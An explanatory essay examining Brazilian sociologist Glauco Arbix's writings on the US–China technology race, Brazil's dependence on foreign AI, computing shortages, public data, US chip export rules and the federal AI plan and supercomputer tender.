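# Glauco Arbix on the US–China AI race and the Global South

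## Who Glauco Arbix is and what he has written on the subject

Glauco Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist and a full professor at the University of São Paulo (USP). He works on technology, innovation and industrial policy, and has run two federal bodies, one that studies the Brazilian economy and one that finances innovation. Since 2018 he has written about the competition between the United States and China, which he treats as a contest over technology, and about what Brazil should do when foreign companies build and own most of the advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that Brazilians use. This work is scattered across formats that include a radio column, jointly signed newspaper articles, lecture slides, a speech and a few longer pieces.

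### A sociologist in government

Arbix was president of the Institute of Applied Economic Research (Ipea) from 2003 to 2006 and of the innovation agency Finep from 2011 to 2015, according to USP's page on him. While at Ipea, he also coordinated a strategy unit that advised Brazil's president.

Ipea is a public foundation attached to the planning ministry. Its researchers study the economy, help ministries plan, and evaluate what their programmes achieve. Finep funds science, technology and innovation. In *Presidente da Finep quer tornar a agência um banco de fomento* (Barros, 2011), an interview with the journalist Carlos Juliano Barros, Arbix said that anyone who wanted to develop technology should come to Finep. He wanted to turn the agency into a development bank and back projects at the leading edge.

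So he has first judged technology programmes and then funded them, and his writing reflects this. He spends little time on whether Brazil has talented scientists (he thinks it does) and a lot on who sets the goal, who pays and whether the money keeps coming. In *2002-2014*, a paper on Brazilian innovation policy, Arbix (2016) reviewed five federal programmes launched between 2004 and 2014. Its subtitle refers to advances, indecision and instability. Four of the five programmes date from years when he headed Ipea or Finep, so he has inside knowledge of them but is also assessing governments he served.

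His academic posts overlap with the public ones. From 2007 to 2011 he was general coordinator of the Observatory of Innovation and Competitiveness, a research group at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. IEA-USP's *Observatório da Inovação e Competitividade* describes one of the group's projects, a joint effort with Ipea to measure innovation inside companies. More recently he has worked at the Center for Artificial Intelligence, which USP runs with the São Paulo state research foundation FAPESP and the American company IBM. FAPESP's *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix* lists him as head of both the Observatory and the centre's humanities area, while his own 2024 bylines list him only as a researcher at the two. In December 2025 he spoke at the launch of a chair in responsible AI that USP created with Google.

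### The texts, by date

Four texts deal with the rivalry, wholly or in part:

- 2018, in the USP sociology journal *Tempo Social*, with Zil Miranda, Demétrio Toledo and Eduardo Zancul. Arbix, Miranda and colleagues, in *Made in China 2025 e Industrie 4.0*, compared Chinese and German programmes for advanced manufacturing and described China's move from catching up to innovating as a difficult one.
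- Undated, on Rádio USP, alone. This is a short column that AUSPIN, USP's innovation agency, lists under a headline about the US–China trade dispute. According to the headline, the dispute is over control of the world's technology.
- 2021, for the business school Fundação Dom Cabral, alone. Arbix, in *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital*, treated technology as a source of geopolitical power, then turned to why Brazilian companies innovate so little.
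- Second half of 2021, slides for a USP course, alone. Arbix (2021), in *China Rides Again*, took students through China's rise and closed on what the two powers are fighting over.

Another six concern Brazil's own position:

- Undated, with data from 2021, a report that the British embassy sponsored, with Marcelo Finger, Fábio Cozman, Rodrigo Brandão, Hugo Neri and Laura Camargo. *A inteligência artificial no Brasil e no Reino Unido* surveyed AI research and business in the two countries and looked for ways to cooperate.
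- 29 November 2021, slides for the same USP course, alone. Arbix (2021), in *Perspectivas para a CT&I no Brasil*, made ten proposals for raising the level of Brazilian science and technology within ten years.
- 4 March 2024, in the business daily *Valor Econômico*, with Fernanda De Negri, Helena Nader, Laércio Cosentino and Pedro Wongtschowski. Arbix, Negri and colleagues (2024), in *A economia do futuro precisa de foco e metas claras*, complained of a large gap in the government's industrial plans where AI should have been.
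- April to June 2024, in the quarterly *Revista USP*, alone. Arbix (2024), in *Potencial e riscos da IA na ciência*, introduced a set of articles on AI in research and objected to the control that a few corporations have over the technology.
- 2 December 2025, in *Valor Econômico*, with Carlos Américo Pacheco and Alexandre Freire. Pacheco, Freire and Arbix (2025), in *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática*, presented the Google chair and its aims.
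- 2 December 2025, a speech at the chair's launch, alone. Arbix (2025), in *De olho no futuro*, explained why the university had gone to Google.

Four of the ten pieces have co-authors. Of the six that Arbix signed alone, two are sets of lecture slides, one is a speech of a few minutes and one is a radio column. The other two, the Dom Cabral essay and the *Revista USP* introduction, are the only pieces in which he argues alone over several pages of print. The US–China rivalry takes up a few paragraphs of the essay and hardly figures in the introduction. Arbix also conceived and organised the *Revista USP* dossier, according to the editorial of Revista USP's *Inteligência artificial na pesquisa científica* (2024). None of the dossier's ten articles has the United States or China in its title.

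The evidence for his view of the US–China race is therefore thin. Slides are the weakest evidence, since a lecturer may put a claim on a slide just to discuss it. The co-signed newspaper articles are also hard to use, because nobody outside the group can tell who wrote which sentence. The signatories of March 2024 included a director of Ipea, the president of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences and the chairman of the software company Totvs, and their article promoted proposals from a presidential advisory council. Freire, who co-signed the December 2025 article, is a senior director at Google. Arbix signed both articles and presumably agrees with them, but he might have written them differently alone.

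### How a country can use AI heavily and still depend on others

Arbix's worry about Brazil rests on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, changes most sectors of an economy. This is one of the more consistent points in his writing. He called AI a constellation of general-purpose technologies in 2021, and Pacheco and colleagues used the same term four years later to explain why AI is more than a tool. His reason, given in the speech, is that AI is the first technology to drastically lower the cost of cognition, and so it reaches work that people had thought only humans could do. If that is right, a country that falls behind in AI also falls behind in farming, medicine, banking and research, which is a much bigger problem than never having learned to make televisions.

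Technological dependence is a country's reliance on technology that others design, own and can withhold or reprice. People often confuse it with lack of access, but a country can become more dependent as it gains access.

Doctors at a hypothetical public hospital in Recife use an American company's AI model to summarise patient records, draft discharge letters and flag suspicious scans. The model runs in another American company's data centre, and the hospital accesses it over the internet and pays by use. Waiting times fall, and the hospital would count as advanced in any survey of AI adoption.

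The supplier might double its price, or replace the version the hospital has tested with one that makes different mistakes. A foreign government might restrict the service, or the real might lose a fifth of its value against the dollar. The hospital could then pay, adapt or stop using the system. It could not repair the model or inspect how it works, and it could not keep the old version running because it never had a copy. Each year of successful use makes leaving harder, since the staff have built their routines around the system and younger doctors have never worked without it. The engineers who learn from the hospital's difficult cases work for the supplier.

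Renting a foreign AI model is riskier for a hospital than buying a foreign scanner, though it's fair to point out that hospitals have always bought foreign machines and nobody expects Recife to build its own MRI scanner. A patient whose tumour the model catches early also has little reason to care who owns it. But a hospital keeps a scanner once it has paid for it, and a local technician can often keep it running, while a model rented by the query can disappear overnight. The risk also grows with scale. One hospital can go back to paper for a week, but the disruption would be much worse for a health system, a tax office and a banking sector that all rent from the same few companies.

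Brazilian writers on health and technology have raised the same problem. In *Desafios da soberania tecnológica*, slides for a March 2025 debate, Ido (2025) called for safeguards to reduce dependence on foreign providers, giving cloud storage as the example. Ido also wanted the World Health Organization to pay more attention to technological dependence. Arbix comes closest to the hospital's situation in the Dom Cabral essay, where he writes that many Brazilian companies settle for using technology, and not always the most advanced.

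The opposite condition is usually called digital sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own decisions about its data, computing infrastructure and software. The hospital is weak on all three, and it could improve on one without the others. If it ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines) on a server in Brazil, no supplier could take the model away and the records would stay in the country, but the server's chips would still be imported. Sovereignty in this sense comes in degrees, and *Soberania digital e inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon and colleagues, 2025) has a section on its various shades. Another section heading equates sovereignty in AI with sovereignty over data, which emphasizes the hospital's records more than the model.

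Other people use the phrase "digital sovereignty" more than Arbix does, and neither of his December 2025 texts contains it. He talks about mastering AI, or about learning, absorbing and developing it, which are words for a skill that a country acquires. A country can gain skill by working closely with a foreign company, but it is much less clear whether it gains control that way. Much of the disagreement over his later position comes from this difference between skill and control.

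"Global South" means the developing countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, taken as a group. Sonaglio and Arf (2025) use the term when they present AI as a question of sovereignty, and they revive "the oil is ours", the slogan of a Brazilian campaign of the 1940s and 1950s. They say Brazilians were told then that their country lacked the ability and resources to exploit its own oil, and are told something similar about AI now. Noronha (2026), in *Alagados*, prefers to write about the world's peripheries, for which AI is a new stage in the old question of development. Arbix mostly writes "developing countries", "emerging countries" or simply Brazil, and he rarely claims to speak for anyone else.

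Brazil is also unusual in the group for how much research it publishes. According to the report for the British embassy, it ranked thirteenth in the world for scientific publications and, on OECD figures, tenth for AI research between 1980 and 2020. But it has evidently been much better at publishing research than at acquiring the means to build the technology. Arbix wrote in 2024 that Brazil was not among the leading producers of AI, and he put it with the majority of countries that struggle to get computing infrastructure, semiconductors and data.

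### Against technological determinism

Arbix stated his general attitude most clearly in the speech of December 2025. He said that he and his colleagues were neither dazzled by a new technology nor "neo-Luddites" who see an apocalypse on the horizon. He also rejected technological determinism, the belief that the logic of technology prevails over society. He held that the course of AI is in dispute and that several paths are open, with different consequences for the population, above all for the most vulnerable.

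Arbix disagrees with the apocalyptic view, but in the same speech he lists bias, disinformation and opaque systems among the risks of AI and says there are strong signs of damage to work and democracy. He thinks regulation can deal with these problems without stifling innovation. His position is not very far from that of the enthusiasts dazzled by AI, since the year before the speech he had called it the most powerful technology that humanity has created.

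Arbix's rejection of determinism also has a limit. He told the audience that AI is so strong that it forces humanity to renegotiate its pacts and habits to adapt to its course and survive it, and that no country, government or university can do without it. A determinist could say the same, so his two positions are consistent only if he regards the arrival of AI as settled and its direction as open. On that view, societies can choose what AI is for, who gains from it and under what rules, but they cannot sensibly refuse it. Someone who thought refusal was a real option, in schools or policing for instance, would find his rejection of determinism rather partial.

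Arbix does not think the places of countries are fixed, and he takes the same view of technologies. In the November 2021 slides he asked whether Brazil was condemned to fall behind and answered "not necessarily", because the new technologies were still immature and left plenty of room to advance. That argument weakens as the technologies mature, and by December 2025 he and his co-authors were warning that Brazil's windows of opportunity would not stay open for ever.

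## The rivalry as a contest over technology, and its lessons for Brazil

Arbix's most direct statement about the rivalry is also his shortest. Auspin's *Disputa comercial entre EUA e China é pelo controle da tecnologia mundial* presents his Rádio USP column in that headline and a single sentence. The headline is about control, while in the sentence Arbix stresses knowing how to transform the world through technology. These ideas differ a little, because a country can control a technology just by keeping it from others, but transforming anything with it takes people who know how to use it. His longer texts are mostly about knowing how to transform things through technology.

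### Countries that change places

In the 2021 essay for Fundação Dom Cabral, Arbix argued that nearly all governments now treat technology as a special kind of asset, because their countries' competitiveness and development depend on it. Technology also brings geopolitical power, he argued, so new technology changes the balance of power between countries. He put the United States, China, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom in the lead, with South Korea, Canada, Israel, France and the Nordic countries just behind. China had long since overtaken the United States in manufacturing output and planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its State Council set that goal in July 2017 and picked companies to lead particular areas, such as Baidu for driverless cars.

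Arbix saw innovation shifting towards Asia, which he thought further unsettled the post-Cold War order. He named India, Taiwan, Singapore and Russia as countries trying to change their position. This is the hopeful part of the essay for Brazil, because a latecomer can aim to move up if the ranking can change.

But the fact that these countries were trying is little evidence that trying works, and Singapore was already rich. Arbix was more pessimistic about the odds in an article he co-wrote three years earlier. He and his colleagues named South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan among the few countries that had moved from catching up to innovating since the Second World War, and thought even they had managed it only partly.

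According to the essay, countries that advance technologically concentrate on efficiency and on innovation that leads to more innovation, while Brazil has usually tried to fill gaps in its supply chains or shrink its trade deficit. A government that follows Brazil's approach identifies what the country imports and pays someone to make it at home. This might produce domestically made tablets, for example, but still leave the country without anyone who can design their chips.

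### How China did it

The 2018 article on Germany's Industrie 4.0 and China's ten-year plan, Made in China 2025, is the most thorough account of China that Arbix has co-written. Members of the team visited companies and laboratories across Germany, but they relied on published research for China and checked it against interviews at the Brazilian embassy.

China's spending on research and development rose from less than 1% of GDP in the early 2000s to just over 2% in 2014. Brazil's started slightly higher but had reached only 1.24% by 2013. Arbix and colleagues admired how long Chinese plans last. One ran from 2006 to 2020 and aimed to cut China's dependence on imported technology to 30% or less. They contrasted this with Brazil, which struggles to set priorities and fund them steadily.

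China also acquired technology by buying the companies that owned it. According to the article, Chinese foreign acquisitions rose from 40 in 2006 to 183 in 2015, with Europe as a special target. In one deal, the Chinese group Midea paid 5.1 billion dollars for control of Kuka, a German maker of factory robots, which alarmed the German government. Such purchases often disappoint, the article argues, because the new owner may be unable to absorb the company's knowledge.

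Arbix and his co-authors concluded that China remained a follower. Only 5% of its research spending went to basic research, compared with 18% in the United States. They also worried that central control, which had helped China catch up faster, would later hold it back. They cited China's attempt to impose a home-grown network standard in the 2000s, which delayed its 3G mobile services by almost a decade.

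That verdict has only partly held up. *Na corrida da IA, EUA lideram em modelos* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times article that ran in Brazil in September, still placed China behind the United States in key areas of AI, but gave China the advantage in infrastructure, adoption and state support. Heavy state involvement, which the 2018 article treated as a likely handicap, now appears among China's strengths.

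### Against protection, and against leaving it to the market

Import substitution is industrial policy that protects domestic firms so that they make what the country once imported. Brazil relied on it for much of the twentieth century, and Arbix considers it outdated. In the essay he accepts that Latin American policy has become broader since then, but complains that protectionist ideas and very closed economies survive. He objects mainly to the effect on incentives; in 2018 he and his colleagues wrote that years in a closed economy had left Brazilian companies complacent, and that only more competition would push them to innovate. In a November 2021 lecture, he proposed opening the economy "responsibly", which suggests he did not want it done all at once.

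He also warned in the essay that Brazil might repeat its failure in microelectronics in the 1970s and 1980s. Brazil then reserved much of its computer market for domestic manufacturers, so the episode supports his argument well.

Arbix is just as dismissive of the classical liberal recipe, and calls the free market's power to produce innovation a mythology. Companies are indispensable, but markets do not automatically match the pace of research, so somebody has to keep funding it while there is nothing to sell. In *Políticas de inovação em nova chave*, Arbix and Miranda (2017) had already objected to the idea that growth comes first and innovation follows as a by-product. They thought this idea tends to return in a fiscal crisis, when the state retreats.

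China's experience does not fit well with the half of this argument that concerns protection. A footnote in the 2018 article acknowledges that Chinese technology companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, benefited from the "Great Firewall", which restricts access to the sites of the Western companies that dominate elsewhere. These three companies are among the main evidence that China had stopped being a land of cheap copies, so a defender of import substitution could fairly argue that the protection they received deserves more than a footnote.

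The best answer is probably that protected Chinese companies still had to compete with each other for a market of nearly 1.4 billion people. A protected Brazilian company would have a much smaller market and perhaps no serious rival. This preserves most of Arbix's case against import substitution, but narrows it to the claim that protection fails when it also removes competition.

### Skilled people, foreign markets and a Brazilian DARPA

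Arbix's own remedy starts with skilled people, because a country without them cannot even copy technology, let alone develop it. He also wants Brazilian companies to compete abroad, even though many could live on the home market alone. A maker of farm machinery that sells only in Brazil can use ten-year-old sensors as long as its local competitors do, but it could not sell the same machine in Germany. He thinks joining high-value global supply chains should be a national goal, not just one for individual firms.

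All this rests on what Arbix calls a tripod of the public sector, universities and companies, which share the risk. He does not mainly blame companies. On paper, Brazil's innovation system resembles those of rich countries, but agencies overlap and quarrel, budgets fluctuate and the law is uncertain. Companies respond by lowering their ambitions and dropping long projects, and some wait for the government to rescue them.

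In the November 2021 lecture, Arbix proposed a long-term pact to raise Brazil's research and development spending to 2% of GDP within ten years. China had passed that level in 2014, so even if Brazil met the target in 2031, it would be roughly where China was 17 years earlier.

Arbix's most specific proposal draws on DARPA, the US military's research agency, which dates from the 1950s. He says it has only about 200 public employees. They choose a goal, assemble coalitions of companies and universities to do the research, and judge the coalitions by their results. The internet and GPS began this way, as military projects that later opened to civilians. The general term for this approach is mission-oriented policy, which organises public funding around a defined goal with targets instead of around a sector.

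Brazilian agencies mostly choose among projects that researchers and companies propose. Under Arbix's scheme, the government would instead announce a challenge, such as a vaccine or a smart farm, and invite others to meet it. He says Brazil does not need a DARPA like the American one. He wants the new approach to be civilian and to run alongside the existing programmes.

Embrapii brings government, companies and research institutes together on industrial projects, and in the essay Arbix praises it as the great integrator of the three. He is not a neutral judge, since he was running Finep when Embrapii started in late 2013.

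The DARPA model has a weakness in Brazil that the essay does not address. DARPA works for a military that can afford to buy what its projects produce. The public health system would be a similar customer for a Brazilian vaccine, but it is much less obvious who would buy a smart farm. Arbix also insists that the new programmes must escape the stop-start funding that has disrupted research on dengue and chikungunya. That is a lot to assume, because he has just spent several pages describing this problem. It would harm a mission with a ten-year goal more than a set of small grants.

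### Robots, and what it means to be a user

To illustrate how far behind Brazilian companies are, Arbix cites figures for 2019 from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The right-hand column below shows the inverse of his numbers.

| | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 918 | 11 |
| South Korea | 868 | 12 |
| Japan | 363 | 28 |
| Germany | 346 | 29 |
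| World average | 113 | 88 |
| Brazil | just over 10 | a little under 1,000 |

At these rates, a factory with 1,000 workers would have about 92 robots in Singapore, 11 at the world average and one in Brazil. The 2018 article makes a similar comparison with China, using figures from the federation's 2016 report. China, with about seven times Brazil's population, bought 49 times as many robots in a year (68,556 compared with 1,407).

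Arbix cites the 2019 figures alongside his complaint that many Brazilian companies go digital only to cut costs, without trying to become more productive. Elsewhere he writes that few of them are ready to master AI or robotics, even partially. Many settle for being users of these technologies because they lack skilled staff and a clear national direction.

The robot figures do not really support the claim about users, however, because robot density measures how much a country uses robots, not whether it can make them. Singapore could import all its robots from Japan and still rank first. The figures suggest that Brazilian industry makes little use of robots, which is a different problem from being only a user, and arguably one that should be addressed first.

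The federation's robot density figures are an even poorer measure of AI use. A welding robot can repeat the same movement for years without machine learning, and a bank that uses AI to screen millions of payments for fraud may not own any robots. The figures cover only manufacturing, so they leave out banks, farms and hospitals. They also tend to be higher in countries that make cars and electronics, where robots are common, and in countries where wages are high enough to make a robot worth buying. Arbix acknowledges at least part of this when he writes that low automation does not settle how digital the Brazilian economy is.

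Arbix had discussed automation publicly in October 2018, at a conference that FAPESP and a German research centre held in São Paulo. Julião reported for FAPESP's news agency that Arbix thought Brazil was behind in technology and robotics but still had time to reorganise. Arbix was presenting research by a team of about 40 people on how new technologies would affect jobs and incomes. He said that forecasts varied wildly, from a billion jobs lost worldwide by 2022 to the robotics federation's expectation of no losses at all. He preferred retraining by companies, with help from the state, to a tax on robots or a universal minimum income. Julião's report does not discuss the United States and China.

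### If the leading countries will not share

Much of the remedy in Arbix's essay depends on interaction with the economies that push innovation forward. Without it, he writes, Brazil will be stuck copying and using outdated technology. The lecture likewise calls for more international cooperation, and the 2018 article calls for partnerships abroad and the purchase of strategic assets. These proposals assume that the leading countries will share their technology, or at least sell it.

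There were already reasons to doubt this in 2021. *Rivalidade EUA China na economia digital*, another essay in the Dom Cabral collection, describes how the United States had created new and possibly insurmountable obstacles for suppliers to Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G equipment. It also covers a Chinese law meant to protect algorithms and source code. Both powers were learning to withhold technology while Arbix was advising Brazil to get closer to the frontier.

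*Chips, poder e barganha*, an article on the dispute from 2010 to 2025, describes how American restrictions began with tariffs and a blacklist of companies and later expanded to include chip controls that also bind companies outside the United States. The article interprets them as selective coercion meant to force an abrupt change in the rules of the semiconductor trade.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited Brazil's access to advanced AI chips. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy the chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were almost entirely shut out. Brazil was in the large middle group, for which the White House put the normal limit at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027.

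The rule would not have affected most Brazilian buyers, such as university laboratories, because orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. But over three years it would normally have allowed all of Brazil only half as many chips as the roughly 100,000 that Elon Musk's company xAI put into a single American data centre in 2024. American cloud companies, however, could have applied for a general authorisation to build much larger data centres in countries like Brazil. The rule would therefore have made it easier for Brazilians to rent computing from American companies than to build their own on a large scale, and countries that rent their computing end up as users of the technology.

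The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with it, so it never limited anything in Brazil. It was still a warning, because it would have restricted Brazil as part of the US rivalry with China, even though Brazil had done nothing to provoke the United States.

The newest rule is narrower. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Brazilian hospital or university could ignore this rule, but it would probably affect a data centre in Brazil that hoped to rent much of its capacity to a Chinese company. The United States therefore still has some say over whom Brazilians do business with.

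One could reply on Arbix's behalf, though he does not make this argument himself, that interaction with the leading economies does not require their generosity. Companies sell technology because it is profitable, and researchers publish because their careers depend on it. The essay also lists ten or more countries at or near the frontier, so Brazil can turn to Germany or South Korea if the United States becomes difficult to work with. The rivalry may even help, because each power has a reason to court countries that the other neglects. Fischer (2026), in *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS*, reports that China has proposed an open AI community within BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Brazil, and that Brazil could use it to develop its own technology. Engineers who have learned to train and adapt models also keep that skill when a supplier leaves, which is a good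 reason to put skilled people first.

The reply is convincing about skills but much weaker about chips. Brazil can find other partners for training and research. But almost all of the most advanced AI chips use American designs or are made with American equipment, so buying them from Germany or South Korea does not avoid American export rules. Like the hospital in Recife, a Brazilian university that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model would still depend on imported chips, and it would need many more of them to train a successor.

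## Data, computing power and the control of AI by a few companies

By 2024 Arbix was writing directly about the shortage of computing power. In his March 2024 *Valor* op-ed and his introduction to the *Revista USP* dossier a few weeks later, he moved from robots and factories to what a country needs to build modern AI, mainly chips, data and trained people. In the introduction, he worries less about rival countries than about a few large companies.

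### An "enormous gap" in the industrial plans

The op-ed grew out of a working group of the Conselhão, a council that advises Brazil's president. The group had proposed a programme of technology hubs, and Arbix and colleagues used the article to promote it. They wanted a hub for future fuels based on USP's expertise, a biotechnology centre run by two public vaccine makers, and research on Amazon biodiversity. They also wanted a national network of AI research centres to use Brazil's large public databases.

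The federal government had just launched a new industrial policy. Arbix and his co-authors said its plans had an "enormous gap" on AI, and that Brazil risked losing the chance to create new industries and start-ups. They added that Brazilian research institutions and companies lacked computers that could efficiently run the large generative models of the time.

Taken literally, that is probably too strong. Running a trained model takes much less computing than training one. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, so just holding them takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is expensive for a university department, but Petrobras, the state oil company, already owned some of the fastest supercomputers in Latin America. It used them mainly to look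 for oil, however, so they were little help to a linguist in São Paulo. The claim is more convincing about access and training. The science ministry (MCTI) later conceded the point about training in *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the text of the federal AI plan, which describes the country's computing infrastructure as insufficient for developing large models.

The op-ed's title calls for focus and clear goals. The article gives one such goal for hydrogen, which a USP centre aims to produce for one dollar a kilogram within five years, without subsidy. It gives no comparable target, budget or deadline for AI, even though it criticises the government for vague missions.

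Brazil was short of computing specialists as well as computers. Four months earlier the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, whose president was Arbix's co-author Helena Nader, had warned that Brazil could not risk being only a user of AI designed abroad. According to its *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), Brazil awarded fewer than 400 doctorates in computing in 2016, compared with about 1,800 a year in the United States. Many of those Brazil trains leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

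### Companies "stronger than most countries"

In the introduction, Arbix argues that Brazil's lag in AI and its shortage of computing power, chips and data matter politically because a few companies dominate AI and these resources. Corporate laboratories have led the field since 2016, when AI moved out of the universities, and he calls these companies stronger than most countries. He says they constrain governments and hold back efforts to regulate them, which leaves only self-regulation. He regards this as a pretence that merely extends the policy followed for digital technology since the 1970s, which has contributed to mass disinformation.

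Investment figures show the companies' financial strength. In *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides from the science ministry, Valadares put private AI investment in the United States at about R$380 billion in 2023, more than 16 times what Brazil's federal plan sets aside for five years from all sources.

But companies lack a government's legal authority. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X across the country, and X returned in October only after paying its fines and complying with the court's orders. So Brazil can shut out a large foreign company, but it would find it much harder to replace what some of these companies supply, and a government will hesitate to block a service it can't replace. X's users had other networks to go to, whereas a hospital that had rebuilt its routines around one AI model might have nothing as good. This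 difficulty is a better argument for domestic capacity than a general comparison of the power of companies and governments.

Arbix proposes a national AI ecosystem with its own rules and institutions, trained professionals and a system for using public data. Without one, he writes, Brazil will struggle to take part in creating the global institutions that set limits on AI. One of his footnotes lists Brazil among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, but signing a declaration takes much less expertise than drafting rules. If nobody in a country can test an advanced model, that country's negotiators have to rely on what the company or another government tells them about it.

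### What a model could learn from public data

Both texts describe the data held by three public bodies as a great national asset. The databases of SUS, the universal public health system, cover hospital admissions, vaccinations, infectious diseases, births and deaths. IBGE, the statistics office, runs the census and large surveys of work, income, prices and harvests. Inep, the education institute, collects data on every school and runs Enem, the university entrance exam, which millions of people take.

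Arbix doesn't say what a model would do with all this, but some of the government's projects suggest possible uses. Valadares lists a R$60 million system to help SUS doctors more quickly diagnose strokes, pneumonia, breast cancer and other conditions, starting in five pilot hospitals. Another project would spot unusual billing, and another would identify pupils likely to drop out. The academy's report mentions a neural network that recognises Chagas disease from an electrocardiogram. Chagas mostly affects poor people who live or have lived in rural Latin America, so a company in California has little commercial reason to work on it, while Brazil has the patients and the records.

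Linking the databases could achieve more. For example, a city that wanted to reduce hospital admissions for childhood asthma could combine SUS records of which children were admitted, IBGE data on which neighbourhoods have crowded housing, and Inep data on where the schools are and how many pupils they have. A model trained on all three might show the city where to send nurses first.

Most of this data, however, is in tables, which are much more useful for training a model to predict admissions than for training one to write Portuguese. A general language model needs enormous amounts of text, such as books, news and transcripts. The text in the public databases is mainly doctors' notes and exam essays, and the notes are among the most private kinds of data.

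Privacy is therefore a serious obstacle. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD of 2018, treats health data as sensitive. It generally exempts anonymised data, but only if nobody could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort. In a small town, a rare disease and a date of birth may be enough to identify someone. In February 2022 Inep cited the law when it withdrew detailed Enem and school data files that researchers had used for years. A stricter rule from 1968 allows IBGE to use people's answers only for statistics, which would be hard to reconcile with training a commercial model on individual census forms.

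The records also have gaps and distortions. SUS's main database of hospital admissions exists to pay hospitals, so it records what they billed for, and a model trained on it could learn billing habits as well as medical practice. People who never reach a clinic leave no record, so the model would have the least data on the places with the worst care.

Arbix deals with some of these obstacles. He mentions the lack of computers in both texts, and in the introduction he calls for more AI professionals and a better data system. He also discusses bias, citing American research which found that five popular chatbots responded differently to questions in African American English and in standard English. But he doesn't mention privacy or the accuracy of public records in either text. Privacy is the bigger omission, because privacy law largely determines who may use this national asset and for what.

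Arbix also leaves open who would profit from his proposal. *Soberania Digital e Políticas públicas em Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Costa, 2025) describes an index of digital sovereignty by Silveira and Xiong, who want the value of a country's data to benefit its population instead of private companies, especially foreign ones. Arbix could agree, but a public database used to train a private company's product might satisfy his proposal without meeting their standard.

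### The federal plan and what it has delivered

President Lula requested a national AI plan on 7 March 2024, three days after the op-ed. The advisory group had already taken its proposals to him, so it may have had some influence, but the dates alone don't show that. The government launched the result, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), in July 2024. It foresees R$23.03 billion in spending from 2024 to 2028, which MCTI divides as follows:

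| Purpose | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in business | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 25% |
| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training and public awareness | 1.15 | 5% |
| Quick projects in areas such as health | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | under 1% |

The business share includes R$9.1 billion for AI in the missions of the industrial policy, so on paper the plan fills the gap that Arbix and his co-authors had complained about. But Valadares shows that R$12.72 billion of the plan's total is credit, which borrowers have to repay, and that R$2.9 billion depends on each year's budget. The plan only partly avoids the unstable science funding that Arbix has long complained about.

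On data, the plan resembles the op-ed's proposal. It includes a catalogue of federal datasets, rules that let agencies share them, a single education database with anonymised access for researchers, and money for language models in Portuguese. It also promises a "sovereign cloud" that only public bodies would manage. The cloud was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the management ministry (MGI) and its partners drew up the *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026), an agreement to develop a national cloud service run on Brazilian territory.

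By November 2025, 25 of the plan's 54 longer-term actions had produced results and another 15 had begun, according to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025). The agencies report their own progress, and even a call for proposals can count as a result. One such call led to a R$93 million programme of AI research institutes, funded until 2030 by CNPq, the federal research council. The most tangible result is an upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer near Rio de Janeiro. The upgrade, which the supplier Atos describes in *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025), uses technology from the American companies Nvidia, Intel and AMD.

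The plan's best-known promise was a new AI supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. In August 2026 the government chose a site near Natal, in the north-east, for a machine costing just over R$1 billion (Vilela, 2026, *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). By then the government was aiming for the top ten, according to Ayres of Reuters.

The *Termo de Referência* (2026) from FACC, the foundation buying the machine for a national computing laboratory, limits the whole system to 3 megawatts of power. An advanced AI chip needs very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so the machine might have 1,500 to 2,000 of them. The xAI data centre of 2024 had about 100,000. A ranking that put Brazil's machine in the world's top ten would have to leave out many private data centres.

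The machine would still be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 chips in about two months in late 2024. A Brazilian team with sole use of the machine could in principle do something similar, if it had the skills and the data. But universities, public agencies and companies will share the machine, and the leading models have improved greatly since then.

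Brazil doesn't have the supercomputer yet. FACC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October 2026 to 4 November, after the presidential run-off, then suspended the tender on 29 October to revise the specifications. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, expects the supplier to be chosen in 2027. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver, so the machine might not arrive until 2028 or 2029, at least four years after Arbix and his colleagues complained that Brazil lacked computers.

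The purchase will reduce some kinds of dependence more than others. The supplier must train Brazilian staff and provide permanent licences for the essential software, and it can earn extra points by sharing the designs of its older servers. These terms fit Arbix's emphasis on skill. FACC gave domestic production a weight of 20% in choosing the winner, twice the weight of price. But Queiroz points out that assembling a machine in Brazil doesn't give Brazilians control over its main chips. Officials told Reuters they expected Nvidia to win.

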